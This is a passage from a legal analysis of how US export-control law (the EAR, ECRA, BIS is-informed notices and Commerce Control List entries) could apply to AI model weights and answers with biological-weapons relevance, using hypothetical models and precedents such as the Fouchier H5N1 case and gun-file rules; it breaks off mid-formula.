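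This theory applies to a model's answers because an answer is specific enough to classify. An expert can compare a written protocol with 1E001, and whether it needs a license then depends on who received it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that exports of certain biological technology to Australia Group countries need no license, so the same protocol might need a license for a user in China but not for one in Canada. The theory can apply even if the weights are never transferred. When a developer sends someone the weights, there is no answer yet to compare with 1E001. The recipient may never ask about a pathogen, and someone who runs the model on a computer abroad receives no answer from the developer. Just Security expressly excludes open-weight models from its analysis.

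The theory makes it harder to argue that the weights themselves are controlled know-how. Much of what a model writes repeats published information, so Just Security relies partly on the model's ability to synthesize information that had not been published. If the model creates that information when it answers, the information was not already in the weights. Both positions could still hold, because a model could also form new knowledge during training, but the government would need evidence about where a given answer came from.

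The theory is a plausible reading of the EAR's text, but it is nearly unworkable as a way to regulate a chatbot. The company would have to classify each answer within seconds, decide whether the information was already public, and establish the nationality and location of a user who may be lying about both. The Just Security article concedes most of this and calls for a risk-based approach focused on the most sensitive fields. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared. The theory also applies to answers given to a company's own foreign staff, which can complicate safety testing.

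### EAR99, the class for unlisted items

Unlisted items fall into EAR99, the residual class, without any decision by BIS. BIS can instead place an item in a temporary class, described in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), if it thinks the item warrants control but has not permanently classified it. BIS's advisory opinion on genes, for example, puts a sequence that cannot perform any biological function in EAR99, even if it otherwise resembles a controlled gene.

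As Cremean points out, a US-origin item that is not on the list is still subject to the rules on end uses and end users, so BIS can apply those rules without showing that weights are know-how for a pathogen. One of these rules requires a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it will be used to design, develop, produce, stockpile or use biological weapons. A laboratory would violate this rule if it sent an unlisted model, without a license, to a customer it knew was running a biological weapons program.

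Before its release, Model A is most likely EAR99. The university therefore generally needs no license to share the files with its foreign students or most foreign collaborators, provided the laboratory doesn't know of a weapons use and no other end-use or end-user rule applies. If the laboratory had trained the model on unpublished data specifically to improve a listed virus, the weights might be 1E001 technology. The university would then probably need a license to give them to a student from China, but might not need one for a student from Germany.

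Model B's weights are probably EAR99 too, leaving aside 4E091, which doesn't depend on a model's biological ability. The company's foreign engineers can usually work with the weights without a license, even if giving them access counts as a deemed export. But if Model B gives a user in China an unpublished method specific to producing a listed toxin, the company may have exported 1E001 technology without a license, even though the model's weights never left the server and remain EAR99.

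## The exclusion for published information

If a developer posts model weights for anyone to download, the weights generally stop being "subject to the EAR", so the control list and country chart no longer apply. This exclusion, in section 734.7 of the regulations, is the main obstacle within the EAR to requiring a license for an open release.

### What counts as published

To qualify under the current rule, which appears in eCFR's *Published*, technology or software must be unclassified and available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS gives five examples:

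- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the information
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference or meeting that the interested public can attend
- unlimited distribution in any form, including posting on a public website
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public if a journal or conference accepts it

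Weights on an open download page plainly fit the fourth example, even if there is a fee, as long as anyone can pay it. The last example is unusual because the work is still private when the author submits it. A laboratory that sends its weights to a foreign journal along with a paper can probably rely on this example, because it covers any "representation of knowledge".

Many developers attach license terms to open weights, so the condition about further dissemination may matter. A term that forbids using the model for weapons probably doesn't affect the exclusion, because it restricts use, not dissemination. But if the terms forbid passing the file on, the weights may not count as published even though anyone can download them. Weights that go only to approved researchers are not published.

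The exclusion is awkward for biosecurity because it removes weights from the EAR if a laboratory gives them to everyone, but not if it screens recipients. A laboratory that screens loses little as long as its weights are EAR99, but if BIS listed them, it would need licenses that a less careful laboratory could avoid by publishing.

### The moment of posting

Suppose Model C's developer opens the model's download page at noon. The weights are subject to the EAR until then because they are unpublished, and publication ends that coverage. It is unclear whether BIS could require a license to open the page.

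The wording gives some support to the view that it could. Technology is published when it "has been made available", and the weights aren't available until the company opens the page. Until then, the company is handling an item subject to the EAR, and it knows people abroad will download it. An older version of the rule, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published information and software*, treated information as published when it "becomes generally accessible", which fits the moment of posting better.

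The counterargument is that opening the download page to the public is not yet an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when someone exchanges the technology with a foreign person. Neither happens before the first foreign download, and by then the file is available to everyone. On this view, the weights are never exported while they are unpublished. But if the developer copied them to a server in Ireland the night before, that would send unpublished technology out of the country.

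BIS's past practice favors the argument against applying the EAR to publication. In official guidance printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), BIS considered the case of a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. BIS said that publishing the paper was not subject to the EAR, although publishing without clearance might violate other rules.

Better evidence comes from *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that moved many firearms from the State Department's control to Commerce's. BIS explained that posting technical data where foreigners can reach it is an export under the State Department's arms regulations, whereas Commerce had historically not controlled posted material, with limited exceptions. When commenters warned that Commerce's approach would let anyone post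 files for printing guns, BIS amended section 734.7. It would hardly have needed to do so if posting already required a license.

The better reading is that BIS can't require a license for an open release while section 734.7 remains unchanged. BIS might still argue otherwise, particularly if it had notified the developer before the release.

### Research intended for publication

A separate exclusion, in section 734.8, applies before publication. The results of fundamental research are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Anyone who qualifies can ignore the question about the moment of posting. The exclusion applies even if no journal ever accepts the work, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

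*Fundamental Research*, a guide from SLAC, the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, quotes the definition of fundamental research. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and its results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must also not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".

A university model like Model A will usually qualify for the exclusion, provided no sponsor can veto publication. The university's foreign students can use the files throughout the project, even if the weights would otherwise be 1E001 technology. A university that trained a model on unpublished data about a listed virus might therefore not need a license for its student from China to use it.

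The exclusion covers what the research produces but not the controlled information that goes into it. If a vaccine company gave the laboratory controlled data on growing that virus, the university might need a license to show the student the data, though not to share the resulting model. The exclusion covers the weights only if the laboratory intends to publish them. If it publishes the paper but withholds the weights because they seem dangerous, the weights are subject to the EAR like any other unpublished technology.

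BIS's notes to the section mention companies as well as institutions, so commercial research isn't automatically disqualified. Model C's developer would still find it harder to qualify. Although it intends to publish the weights, BIS could reasonably call the research proprietary if the developer keeps its training data and methods secret for business reasons.

Federal research policy also favors openness. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to agreements between universities and companies, quotes a policy that the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires control, and otherwise leave it unrestricted. But the policy allows restrictions under US statutes such as ECRA, so BIS could restrict this research without breaching the policy, although doing so would fit poorly with the policy's purpose.

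### The encryption and firearm exceptions

BIS can narrow section 734.7 by amending its own regulations, within whatever limits the statutes and the First Amendment impose, and it has already done so. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the section had one exception, for encryption software. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), it also has one for certain files used to make firearms.

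Published encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 remains subject to the EAR, partly for historical reasons. Until 1996 the State Department controlled much encryption software as a munition. President Clinton then moved it to Commerce by executive order, reasoning that the government controls such software for what it does rather than for any information it conveys. BIS accordingly stated, in guidance printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), that its usual answers about publication did not apply to the transferred software. Publicly available 5D002 object code can nonetheless fall outside the EAR if the corresponding source code meets conditions in section 742.15(b).

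The firearm exception is narrower. It applies only if all of these are true:

- The software or technology is for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), under one of four ECCNs.
- Someone makes it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code.
- It is ready to go into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that will make the part.

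People can still publish books about making guns. They can also discuss the files, or mail them to other Americans on a drive.

The original proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in May 2018, had no such exception. BIS received nearly 3,000 comments, many of which objected to the free posting of gun files. It conceded that printed guns have little military value, but concluded that easy, untraceable distribution online could arm hostile groups and undermine work against trafficking. It considered the exception appropriately tailored because the files are "functional", meaning they can cause a machine to make a gun.

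Commerce began licensing the files on May 26, 2021, when an order blocking part of the State Department's companion rule ended, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021). BIS then read the exception broadly. International Trade Insights reports that, in BIS's view, even files posted before that date need a license, and no license exception is available. The exception can also cover a file that a program can convert into code for making a listed firearm.

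That last position partly answers an objection in Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*. The gun-control group cites several states' complaint that the exception doesn't cover design files that common software can convert into printable ones. But a file that still needs conversion isn't obviously "ready for insertion" into a machine, and BIS's position would have been stronger if the rule had mentioned conversion.

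The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) rescinded most of a stricter 2024 firearms rule to reduce the burden on gun makers, but it left the exception for posted files in place. The exception was still in force in August 2026.

### What an exception for biological models would have to say

BIS could use the firearm exception as a template. A version for biological models might read:

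> Model weights classified under [a new ECCN] remain subject to the EAR when a person posts them on the internet in a form that a computer can run, or can convert into such a form with commonly available software.

The reference to an ECCN is essential because the exception would only keep the weights subject to the EAR, and an EAR99 item generally needs no license. The license requirement would have to come from a list entry or a notice, and 4E091 would not work because it excludes open-weight models. BIS would also have to amend section 734.8, or a model like Model A would remain outside the EAR as fundamental research. Finally, BIS would have to decide whether to keep the provision that lets authors send unpublished work to journals.

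Dangerous weights would be much harder to identify than gun files. An engineer can inspect a gun file and establish that it can be used to make a receiver, but nobody can tell from a file of weights how much the model would help someone make a pathogen. BIS would therefore have to use a substitute, such as the training data, the computing power used in training or test results.

BIS would also have to decide which modified copies the rule covers. If it covered only the exact file that officials had tested, a developer could avoid it with a few minutes of further training. A rule covering everything derived from that file could apply even to a version that no longer had the dangerous ability.

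The "functional" argument is weaker here too. G-code directs a printer to make a gun part, but a language model's weights produce text that a person must read, judge and act on in a laboratory. A biological design tool is closer to G-code because a DNA synthesizer can make the sequences the tool generates, but a specialist still has to choose a design and test it.

Both existing exceptions kept controls that the State Department had exercised before the items moved to Commerce. An exception for biological models would require researchers to get licenses for a kind of publication they have been free to make. That wouldn't make the exception unlawful, but BIS would need to justify it more fully than it justified the one for gun files.

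### The Dutch license for an influenza paper

The Netherlands has already applied export controls to a biology paper. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Because ferrets have airways similar to those of humans, the virus might have been able to spread between people. Fouchier planned to publish the work, which the US National Institutes of Health had funded, in the journal *Science*.

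That December a US government advisory board recommended against publication unless the team removed certain details of the method. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication. In March the board accepted a revised version, though a third of its members remained opposed.

The Dutch government then intervened under a European Union regulation that required permission to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, even by email. The list included highly pathogenic H5 viruses. *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time a European government had required a scientist to get an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal. Many officials wanted to block publication outright but lacked the legal means, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch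 export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). *Gain-of-Function Debate* (Van der Bruggen, 2015) reports that the government saw the export license as "the only instrument available".

Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export license, but eventually did so under protest. The maximum penalty for exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. The government granted the license on April 27, 2012, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that day. *Science* published the paper in June.

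Erasmus nevertheless challenged the requirement in court. The EU regulation exempted information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied. On September 20, 2013, the district court in Haarlem disagreed. It interpreted the exemptions narrowly because it considered nonproliferation a priority of the regulation. The court found that the study went beyond known methods, and cited *Science*'s willingness to publish it as a sign of novelty. It also found that creating an airborne virus was a practical goal rather than basic research, and said that researchers can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic. Similar Dutch studies would therefore also need a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

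In mid-2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Erasmus had already received its license and no longer had a legal interest in the dispute, so the Haarlem court should not have decided the case. The appeal court did not rule on whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a license. The government saw the outcome as a vindication. Van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had followed the case, told Arms Control Law that most people involved believed researchers still had to apply. A scientist who wanted the courts to settle the question would have to sue after being refused a license or before applying for one.

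A US laboratory could very likely have submitted the same paper without a Commerce license. The exclusion in Section 734.7 expressly covers manuscripts submitted to journals, whereas the Haarlem court asked whether the information was already public. The US definition of fundamental research, as SLAC quotes it, depends on openness and does not exclude work with a practical goal.

Enemark also points out that the government in this case could only refuse a publication license or allow full publication, and that it had no reliable data for weighing the public health benefits against the risk of misuse. He proposes a permit to send sensitive findings only to named researchers who need them. A developer could share weights the same way, but one leak would defeat the restriction.

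The Dutch government also acted late, after the experiment was finished and Fouchier had announced the results at a conference in Malta, though before the full method appeared in print. Export controls are still difficult to apply to academic work, according to Héau (2025), a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

### Models A, C and D

If the project qualifies as fundamental research, Model A's weights are outside the EAR both before and after the laboratory posts them. If a sponsor has the right to block publication, the ordinary rules, including the deemed-export rule for the foreign students, apply until the weights are public. Either way, the university probably needs no license to post the weights unless BIS narrows the exclusions.

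Model C's weights are subject to the EAR today. Sending them to a foreign tester before the release would be an export, though probably one that needs no license. Once the company posts them without limits on redistribution, the EAR will no longer cover them, and any license requirement that depends on that coverage will end. BIS could prevent this by amending section 734.7 before the release, but it has only a month. The firearm exception took 20 months from the original proposal to the final rule, though that rule also moved whole categories of weapons to Commerce's control.

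Model D's weights have been public for a year and are outside the EAR. An exception like the one for gun files could bring copies in the United States under the EAR, because the EAR can cover foreign-made items located there and BIS has applied the gun-file exception to files already online. US companies that host Model D, or their own fine-tuned versions of it, might then have to get a license or take the files down. The Chinese company's own copies in China would generally remain outside the EAR. If a US company fine-tunes Model D and keeps the new weights private, those weights are already subject to the EAR because they are unpublished.

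## Requiring a license by notifying the developer

BIS can require a single developer to get a license by sending it a notice, without amending any rule. Exporters call this an "is-informed" letter because the recipient "is informed" that certain exports or activities now need a license. The item doesn't have to be on the Commerce Control List, so a notice could cover a model that is otherwise EAR99. BIS could also get a notice to Model C's developer well before next month's release.

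### What a notice says and whom it binds

Each is-informed letter specifies which items or activities need a license, how BIS will review applications and how to apply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). A recipient who goes ahead without a license violates the EAR and faces the usual penalties. BIS also sends "red flag" letters, which warn an exporter that a customer may have passed goods on illegally. The exporter can still ship after resolving that concern, whereas an is-informed letter requires the exporter to apply for a license.

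Section 744.4 of the EAR, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, covers notices about biological weapons. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give individual notice under it. Notice can be oral if a signed letter follows within two working days. The section doesn't require BIS to show its evidence or hear from the developer first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick himself signed the June 2026 notice to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the notice had needed no interagency review.

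A letter binds only its recipient. BIS can bind everyone by giving notice through a public amendment to the EAR. The government doesn't publish individual letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Outsiders have often learned of them because publicly traded companies told their investors. Model A's university has no shareholders, so a notice to it might stay secret, in which case another laboratory building a similar model would get no warning.

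Section 744.4 sets no expiry date for a notice, but BIS can withdraw or narrow one with a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that BIS narrowed the Anthropic notice this way two weeks after issuing it, letting approved organizations use one of the two models.

### Earlier notices on chips and design software

On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, and its competitor AMD also reported new restrictions, according to Fortune (2022). Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) says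 that the legal basis was section 744.21, which concerns military end uses, and that BIS rarely sent letters imposing such requirements at the time.

The notice also covered future Nvidia chips with roughly similar performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). This meant Nvidia couldn't avoid the notice by renaming a product. A notice about a model could cover later versions in the same way, but BIS would need a measure of biological ability as clear as a chip's data rate, and no such measure exists.

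BIS used the power again in April 2025, for Nvidia's H20 chip. The stated risk was that someone would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. The government said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion.

The next month, BIS sent letters to companies that make software for designing chips. Cadence needed a license whenever a party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) calls this novel because such letters had traditionally named particular customers. However, the 2022 notice to Nvidia had already covered all of China and Russia. Software already installed in China kept working, but the companies couldn't supply updates or patches. Similarly, a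 notice sent after Model C's release could stop only new versions.

BIS rescinded Cadence's May 23 letter on July 2, effective immediately, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice* (2025). Synopsys (2025) announced that its May 29 letter had also been rescinded. Kirkland & Ellis had connected the letters to a dispute with China over rare earth minerals and suggested that the government might retract them if relations improved. If that was why BIS rescinded them, it can use a notice as leverage in negotiations and withdraw it without finding that the risk has gone.

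All of these notices concerned sales to particular countries. They show that BIS can act quickly and that companies comply, but they provide little support for requiring a license to release a file that a developer plans to give to everyone.

### What Congress authorized

ECRA gives Commerce two powers to require a license by notifying someone, both in section 4813. Under section 4813(a)(15), Commerce must "establish and maintain processes to inform persons", either individually or by amending a regulation or order, that they need a license to export. Section 4813(e) lets the Secretary tell US persons that they need a license for certain activities, whether or not anything is exported. "US persons" here include citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston can therefore be a foreign person under the deemed-export rule and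 a US person under section 4813(e).

A biological notice should satisfy one of the sections in part 744 of the EAR, each of which has its own conditions. Section 4813(a)(15) directs Commerce to maintain "processes", BIS created those processes in part 744, and an agency generally has to follow its regulations until it changes them. The government could still argue that the provision lets BIS require a license for any export it chooses, because it does not mention weapons or specify how serious a risk must be.

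Section 4813(d) describes the activities that section 4813(e) covers. US persons must get a license to export a biological weapon, or to engage in "other activities that may support" its design, development, production or use. The requirement applies even to "items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". An American engineer who went abroad to help a weapons laboratory run Model D would need a license, even though Model D's weights are outside the EAR.

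Under Section 4813(f), the Secretary "shall deny" an application if the activity "would make a material contribution" to a biological weapon. Once BIS finds a material contribution, the activity's medical or economic benefits can't justify approval. An activity that only "may support" a weapon can also require a license, but BIS is free to grant it. Under BIS's *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*, an export intended for a biological weapons program or for biological terrorism automatically counts as a material contribution.

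### Three rules that could support a notice

Besides section 744.4, BIS might use section 744.6, which eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* sets out, or section 744.22, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The important differences are in the wording:

| Section | What BIS must find | What the notice can cover | How BIS reviews applications |
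|---|---|---|---|
| 744.4(b) | "an unacceptable risk of use in or diversion to" chemical or biological weapons activities, "anywhere in the world" | "a specific export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)", or exports "of specified items to a certain end-user" | Case by case; denial if the export would make a material contribution |
| 744.6(c)(1) | that an activity "could involve the types of 'support'" the section defines, including support for biological weapons | activities of US persons | Denial if the support would make a material contribution |
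| 744.22(b) | an "unacceptable risk" that a military-intelligence end user will get the item, or that someone will put it to a military-intelligence end use | "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country) of any item subject to the EAR" | Presumption of denial |

Section 744.22(b) is the least suited to biological weapons. It concerns the military intelligence services of China, Russia and a few other countries, and the "end use" must involve military items. US munitions controls cover toxicological agents, so a weapon made for Russian military intelligence might qualify, but a terrorist group's weapon would not. BIS nonetheless cited this section in its notice to Anthropic, which reportedly arose from concern about cyberattacks.

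Section 744.4(b) fits a biological model best because it expressly covers biological weapons, applies worldwide and requires a risk, rather than proof, that a customer is making a weapon. It is one of the "catch-all" controls that, according to CSET, the government created in the early 1990s for widely available items that were still useful to weapons programs. That is a fair description of a general-purpose model. The section can apply to EAR99 weights, but not to published ones.

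Section 744.6 is a better choice when no controlled item is transferred. US persons' activities related to biological weapons are themselves subject to the EAR, so BIS doesn't have to show that the model is subject to the EAR.

### Does BIS have to identify a user?

An open release has no "certain end-user", so a notice under section 744.4(b) would have to treat the release as "a specific export".

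There is a reasonable case for this. The regulation mentions an end-user only in the second of its two options, which suggests the first doesn't need one. Model C's release involves a known company, file and date. BIS also doesn't need to identify a weapons program, since the section refers to a risk "anywhere in the world". Exporters who know a customer is making biological weapons already need a license under section 744.4(a), so the notice power would add little if BIS had to prove the same thing.

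However, if 100,000 foreigners download a file, that is 100,000 exports, and BIS could not specify any of them in advance. If "a specific export" could mean every export of an item to everyone, BIS would never need the option for "specified items to a certain end-user". The factors for reviewing applications are also written for exports that have a customer. They include the specific end use, the importing country's nonproliferation record and any assurances that nobody will use the item for weapons. Model C's developer could not provide most of this information.

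BIS's descriptions support this narrower reading. *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) associates section 744.4(b) with "a certain end-user" and with the Australia Group's catch-all guideline. BIS's 2024 guidance describes is-informed letters as covering "specific items going to specific entities or destinations". The word "destinations" could cover a notice about a whole country, as with chips, but not obviously one about the entire world.

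If BIS could rely on a general risk, it would also have to explain what makes that risk unacceptable. Suppose that each person who downloads a model has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying to make a biological weapon. With five million independent downloads, the chance that at least one person tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 39 percent

The figures are invented. The same calculation applies to a popular spreadsheet program, so the number of users alone can't make the risk unacceptable. BIS would also need evidence that the model would substantially help such a person, and existing tests provide little.

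Section 744.4(b) is best read as requiring the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to identify the exports by more than the item itself, but not to identify a weapons program. A shipment of weights to one foreign laboratory would qualify, exports to one country might, and an open release probably would not. BIS could remove this requirement by amending the section, since the statute's notice power doesn't contain the word "specific". BIS chose rulemaking in November 2026 to control chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites the possible use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as one reason, but the license requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data center, not on a particular weapons program.

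### Is posting weights "support"?

Section 744.6 defines "support" in four parts. Three cover moving items not subject to the EAR between or within foreign countries, or facilitating such movements, so posting a file from California doesn't fit them well. The fourth is "Performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a weapons end use. Posting free weights need not involve a contract, but hosting them could be a service, and the employees who post them do so as part of their employment.

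The harder question is what the developer must know. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of "a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The definition of support, read literally, requires only knowing that the work *may* help, but a more plausible reading is that the person must know of an actual weapons effort that it may help. Under the literal reading, Model C's developer might know enough from its own safety tests. But a microbiology professor also knows that a student may someday misuse the course, and the rule can't sensibly require a license for every such course.

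ECRA gives this reading some support, because it directs the President to control activities "relating to specific" biological weapons, although "specific" might only mean the kinds of weapons listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved away from that reading. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) replaced a test of whether an activity "will directly assist" a weapons end use with a test of whether it "will support" one, but kept the knowledge requirement. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) likewise warned US persons that helping to train AI models for Chinese companies could need a license when there is "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

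A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may make the developer's own knowledge less important. Under section 744.6(c)(1), BIS needs to say only that an activity "could involve" support for a weapons end use. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* applies the controls when someone "knows, or is informed by BIS", that an activity will support such a use.

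BIS has already used this power broadly. It informs all US persons in section 744.6(c)(2) that supplying certain chip factories, including factories in China, could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, without identifying a weapons program. The same section exempts published information, but only from these chip rules, which suggests that published information can still count as support elsewhere in the section. Section 744.6 therefore gives the government its best argument for requiring a license for an open release, by notice, without amending the published-information exclusion.

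The argument is still weak if nobody can identify a user. The chip rules specify the destination and the type of factory, while an open release has neither. The developer would also learn nothing new from a letter warning that someone may misuse the weights. The argument would be much stronger if BIS told the developer that a particular group was trying to make a pathogen and was waiting for the model. Without such information, posting weights to unknown users is probably not support for biological weapons.

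A broad reading could also discourage safety work. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a researcher who tests a model's safeguards by getting it to explain how to modify a pathogen. They think good-faith testing should not count as assisting with a weapon, but want BIS to say so explicitly. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general authorizations to conduct such tests.

If BIS did treat an open release as support, it would also have to apply the mandatory-denial rule. It would have to decide whether posting the weights "would make" a material contribution to a weapon when the supposed weapon-maker is unknown. A license with conditions would be little help, because BIS couldn't enforce those conditions against anonymous downloaders.

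### Models A, B and C

BIS can't use section 744.4(b) for Model A if the project qualifies as fundamental research. If the project doesn't qualify, BIS could require a license before the university sends the weights to a foreign laboratory that BIS suspects of weapons work. It could also try to require one for the foreign students' access, but it should have a reason to think a particular student poses a risk. A section 744.6 notice doesn't depend on the weights' status, but BIS would have to explain how posting them alongside a scientific paper supports a weapons effort.

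BIS could use section 744.4(b) to stop Model B's company from sending a copy of the weights to a suspect data center abroad, or from giving a particular foreign engineer access, provided that access counts as an export. It is less clear whether ordinary customers' remote use of the model is an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The notice to Anthropic was based on the opposite assumption, and Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. When BIS can name a dangerous customer, it can avoid the question by using section 744.6, because answering that customer's questions is a "service". The company can then close that customer's account and keep serving everyone else.

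Before Model C's release, BIS could lawfully use a notice under section 744.4(b) to require a license for particular transfers, such as giving the weights to a suspect foreign tester. It probably couldn't use a notice to cover the public posting, because the posting isn't "a specific export" and because published weights are no longer subject to the EAR. BIS could instead argue that the posting is "support" under section 744.6, but that argument has the weaknesses already described.

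The developer might comply anyway, because testing its argument by posting the weights would mean risking criminal penalties for an act it couldn't undo. It also couldn't easily limit the release to Americans, since a public download page doesn't reveal a visitor's nationality. Anthropic disabled its models for all users in June 2026 because it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice. A notice to Model C's developer could therefore stop the release everywhere, including in the United States, even if a court would later find that BIS had no power to send it.

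## Adding model weights to the Commerce Control List

An entry on the Commerce Control List binds everyone who has a matching item, while an is-informed notice binds only the company that receives it and probably can't stop an open release. BIS can write a new entry to cover exactly the models it is concerned about. It has listed model weights once, in January 2025, when it created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the largest closed models. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the entry, and in November 2026 it rescinded the rule that created it. The entry's criteria did not include biological ability, but they show how BIS has defined weights, measured a model and decided who needs a license.

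### Ways onto the list

BIS usually adds an entry by amending the EAR under its general power in section 4813. It drafts the text, consults other departments such as Defense, State and Energy, and sends important rules to the White House for review. It can publish a proposal and wait for comments, or issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS asks for comments. BIS can use the faster option because ECRA exempts its rules from most of the usual procedural requirements.

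Section 4817 of ECRA provides a second route, for technologies too new for the existing lists. Under subsection (a), the President must lead "a regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies. A technology qualifies if it is "essential to the national security of the United States" and isn't already among the critical technologies that another statute defines, such as weapons and nuclear equipment. The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment, and advice from BIS's technical committees. They must take into account:

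- how far the technology has developed in foreign countries
- the effect that controls may have on its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad

The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

Under subsection (b), the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on whatever the process identifies. These can begin as interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". At a minimum, the Secretary must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including those under an arms embargo, such as China. The Secretary must consider the likely users and uses when setting the level of control. The Secretary can't use the section to control informational materials that another statute protects.

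Interim controls under section 4817(b) may not come in time for Model C, whose developer plans to release it next month. Subsection (b) applies to technology that the agencies have already identified under subsection (a), a process that includes public comment. It is better read as letting the agencies impose interim controls only after they identify a technology and before they publish a full regulation. Section 4817 would therefore be slower than an interim final rule under section 4813. Its advantage is that the agencies would have to consider foreign models like Model D before acting. When BIS first asked for comments on possible emerging technologies, in November 2018, its 14 categories included both biotechnology and artificial intelligence.

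The third route is a temporary "0Y521" entry, where Y stands for the letter of the product group, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521. Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to create one. The item must give the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or there must be foreign policy reasons to control it. An entry lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant international group. Any further extension requires the head of BIS to determine that it serves national security or foreign policy. If the entry expires, the item becomes EAR99.

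BIS has used this route for AI software. On January 6, 2020, it listed certain programs for training a neural network to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite images and similar data. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* reproduces the entry, which covered a program only if it did four things:

1. let the user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface
2. adjusted those examples for scale, color and rotation
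3. trained a network on them
4. used the trained network to find the object in new images

The entry covered only programs with all of these features. BIS amended the table in January 2021 and January 2022, and the last expiry date was January 6, 2023, exactly three years after the first listing.

A temporary entry can identify an item by its model number, so BIS could list Model C by name before next month. To cover slightly altered copies, BIS would have to add a broader description. The entry would control private transfers of the weights but would stop applying once the developer published them, unless BIS also narrowed the exclusion for published information.

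### How 4E091 worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also restricted exports of AI chips. The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and defined parameters as any values learned during training. Its number falls in the range for national security controls, but BIS gave regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for control.

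An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication or addition. BIS illustrated the count with a simple network:

training operations = 6 × N × D

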